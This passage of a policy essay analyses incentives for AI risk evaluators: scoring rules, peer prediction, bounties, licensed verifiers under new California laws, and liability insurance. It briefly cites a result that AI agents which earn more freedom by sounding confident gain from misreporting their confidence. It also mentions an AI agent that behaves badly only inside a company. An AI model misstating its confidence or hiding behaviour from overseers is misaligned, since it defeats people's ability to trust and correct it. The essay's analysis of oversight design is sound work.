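where the outcome is 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. An evaluator who believes the risk is 0.2 and says so will score 0.96 if nothing happens and 0.36 if the harm occurs. Its expected score is 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.84. If it says 0.05 instead, it expects 0.8175. For any belief p and forecast r, a false forecast costs (r − p)² on average, so telling the truth is always best.

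But if forecasting 0.05 also helps the evaluator win its next contract, and that side benefit is worth more than 0.0225 on the same scale, the evaluator does better by lying. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result of this kind for AI agents that report how confident they are and get more freedom when they sound confident. The same mathematics applies to evaluators. If the side benefit rises steadily by a total of 0.1 as the forecast falls from 1 to 0, an evaluator who believes 0.2 does best by forecasting 0.15. The paper also shows that the number of outcomes needed to detect such a bias grows with one over the square of the bias, which here means hundreds of outcomes.

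Making the evaluator's pay depend more heavily on the forecast's score can restore honesty, but it exposes the evaluator to large financial risk. If a low forecast would bring the evaluator $500,000 in future business, each point of the score has to be worth more than $22.2 million. An honest evaluator who forecast a 0.2 probability of harm would then earn $13.3 million less if the harm occurred than if it didn't. Few evaluators could bear that risk, so it is much cheaper to remove the side benefit by having someone other than the developer choose the evaluator.

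#### Why rare harms defeat scoring

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe this year, and an evaluator who knows this reports the chance as zero. The lie lowers the evaluator's expected quadratic score by 0.001², or one millionth of a point. If the evaluator is paid $1 million per point, the lie lowers their expected pay by one dollar.

A logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, punishes such lies much more. At $1 million per point, reporting a risk of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 costs the evaluator about $3,600 on average. But the penalty falls mainly if the catastrophe happens, when the evaluator may be bankrupt anyway. Even after 100 such models have each been in use for a year, there is a 90% chance that no catastrophe has occurred and that an evaluator that lied has a better record than an honest one.

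A good warning can also be scored as a mistake if an evaluator predicts an attack and the developer prevents it by fixing the model. Lovén and colleagues cite a 2014 result by Chen and others that honest forecasting is possible if the decision-maker sometimes chooses at random and adjusts the scores to compensate. No sensible regulator would do that here, because it would mean occasionally releasing a model that the evaluator considers dangerous.

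Scoring therefore works better for frequent, harmless events that are related to the danger. An evaluator could forecast how many of 50 new attacks will get past a model's safeguards, or what score a second team will get. These forecasts can be checked within weeks. The results show whether the evaluator understands the model, but not whether the evaluator is right about catastrophes.

### Comparing evaluators with each other

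Peer prediction rewards an evaluator according to how its report compares with another evaluator's, so nobody needs to know whether a model really has a flaw. Paying evaluators just for agreeing doesn't work when flaws are rare. Suppose 5% of models have a flaw and each evaluator's test gives the right answer 80% of the time. An evaluator that finds a flaw should expect a second evaluator to find one only 30% of the time, because most findings are false alarms. If it gets $1 for agreeing, it expects 30 cents from reporting the flaw and 70 cents from hiding it.

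The payer can fix this by paying more for agreement on the less common answer. In this example, honest evaluators report a flaw 23% of the time, so agreement on "flaw" pays $1/0.23, or $4.35, and agreement on "no flaw" pays $1/0.77, or $1.30. The evaluator that found a flaw now expects $1.32 from reporting it and $0.90 from hiding it. An evaluator that found no flaw also expects to earn more by reporting that result truthfully.

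But two evaluators who agree to always say "no flaw" will each get $1.30 every time, while honest ones average $1.10. The payer can counter this by deducting an amount based on how often their answers match on unrelated models. Evaluators who always give the same answer then earn nothing.

All these schemes assume that evaluators examine the same question, make independent mistakes and don't collude. Those are strong assumptions in a small field where evaluators know each other and share methods. If two evaluators both use weak elicitation, peer prediction will reward them for missing the same danger. Peer prediction is therefore most useful when the second evaluator uses a different method and doesn't know who the first is.

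### Bounties

A bounty pays anyone who can demonstrate a specific flaw, such as a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. The payer doesn't have to judge anyone's skill in advance or trust their opinion, because the payer can test the flaw directly. Bova cites evidence that software companies' bounties reliably find flaws and cost about as much as hiring a few extra engineers.

An unclaimed bounty is harder to interpret than a claimed one. If a search costs $20,000 and the bounty is $100,000, people will search only if they think they have more than a 20% chance of success. When nobody claims the bounty, the flaw may not exist, or people may have thought their chances were below 20% and not searched. Raising the bounty to $1 million lowers that cutoff to 2%, so a larger unclaimed bounty is stronger evidence that a model is safe, but only if many skilled people knew about the bounty and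 had enough access to the model.

Bounties also require someone to demonstrate the flaw safely, which is difficult if the danger is a new pathogen or an AI agent that behaves badly only inside the company. Bova considers company bounties different from government payments per catch, because a company that offers a bounty wants to find the flaw and isn't punished for it. Developers would have a reason to make flaws harder to find if a regulator fined them for every bounty claim.

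### Licensed private verifiers

Several American proposals would leave evaluation to private firms but have the government license them. The government would set the safety outcomes it wants, and these firms, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), would compete to certify developers. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, calls the idea "regulatory markets". Dean Ball, a policy analyst, compares his version to bank supervision, and the nonprofit Fathom has turned that version into model legislation.

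Supporters of private verification argue that legislators know too little about advanced AI to write good technical rules, and that any rules they did write would soon be out of date. They say private verifiers are closer to the technology and that competition should make them improve their methods. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, describes this case but objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers.

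The threat of losing its license can deter a verifier from being lenient to keep a client, but this depends on how much of the verifier's business the client provides. Suppose leniency makes a client 30 percentage points more likely to stay, and a verifier caught being lenient loses its license and all its future business. If the client provides 1% of the verifier's business, leniency gains the verifier an expected 0.3% of its business, so a 0.3% chance of being caught is enough to deter it. If the client provides half, the chance of being caught has to be at least 15%. Licensing therefore works much less well in an industry with a few huge developers than in one with hundreds of small ones.

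Hadfield's plan also assumes that the state can recognize bad evaluations by their outcomes, even if it can't write the rules. That is plausible for common harms such as fraud, because a lax verifier's clients will soon have a worse record than others. But a verifier that overlooks the risk of a rare catastrophe may have a perfect record for years.

The Gujarat auditors were also private firms, so the dispute is more about how evaluators are chosen and paid than about whether they are public or private. A state could license private verifiers, assign them to developers at random and pay them from a levy. This would keep most of what Hadfield and Ball want, except that verifiers would no longer compete for developers as clients. They could compete on accuracy instead if the state gave more work to those that did well in repeated tests.

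#### What governments have adopted

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, on 9 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. AI Frontiers reports that the bill failed, an understandable mistake given how much it changed. The final law doesn't protect certified developers from lawsuits, as one earlier version would have. It also doesn't create the seven-member commission to write safety standards that was in the version the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed in July. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that no seven people could know enough.

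Under the law, California will designate qualified auditors as IVOs, but no developer has to hire one. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer under review may pay the IVO at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but the IVO could still be influenced by the hope of being hired again, which matters more. IVOs must report funding changes that affect their independence, so a regulator could notice if one came to rely on a single developer.

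Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law will have to register with the state. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors can't review their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject matter at the developer within the past year. They also can't do an audit if a financial interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. It is unclear whether getting most of their income from one developer would count as such an interest.

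CalMatters also reports that the law bars registered auditors from retaliating against employees who are whistleblowers, which partly fills a gap in the protections for evaluators' staff. The CBS News headline, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, is misleading because neither law requires a developer to get an audit.

An executive order of 18 September moved the deadline for the IVO rules from January 2028 to May 2027. It also asked for recommendations by 16 November on placing IVOs inside leading AI companies. Such placements would go well beyond either law.

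Connecticut's law, passed in spring 2026, sets up a pilot in which the state can approve up to five IVOs. As in California, their certification will help a developer in court without fully protecting it. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House in July, would go further by requiring the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs that report to federal overseers. An earlier draft required this twice a year and gave IVOs access to unredacted records. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September also calls for an external auditor, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

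### The insurance alternative

AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that whoever assesses the risk also loses money if the assessment is wrong. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion and thinks there is a 2% chance each year of having to pay the full amount. It needs an annual premium of at least $20 million to break even. If the true chance is 3%, it loses an average of $10 million a year at that premium, so it would be willing to pay $1 million for an evaluation that corrected the mistake. An insurer that exaggerates the risk could also lose business to a competitor offering a lower premium.

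Compulsory insurance would also solve the access problem. A developer can refuse METR access and still release its model, but it couldn't operate without insurance, so it would have to show insurers what they asked to see. If the law required developers to publish their premiums and coverage limits, outsiders would get an estimate of the risk from insurers with money at stake. Here, the premium is $20 million for $1 billion of coverage, or 2%.

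However, an insurer has little reason to study harm beyond its policy limit. Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that costs $100 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer would pay at most $1 billion, so its expected loss is only $1 million. It therefore has 1% of society's incentive to find out whether the danger is real. It would also ignore harm that victims couldn't successfully sue over, so compulsory insurance needs clear liability rules to work.

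Developers would still choose their insurers, and would prefer whichever one estimated the lowest risk. An insurer that underestimated the risk of common accidents would soon lose money and raise its prices, but one that underestimated the risk of rare catastrophes could collect premiums for decades before anyone discovered the mistake, and its managers might have retired by then. A state could therefore leave ordinary accidents to insurers and use a levy to pay randomly assigned evaluators to look for catastrophic risks.

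Insurers may also refuse to cover AI at all. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments rule quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and require any leading developer that wants a government contract to carry explicit AI coverage. That would test whether insurers can price these risks before a law forces every developer to buy a policy.
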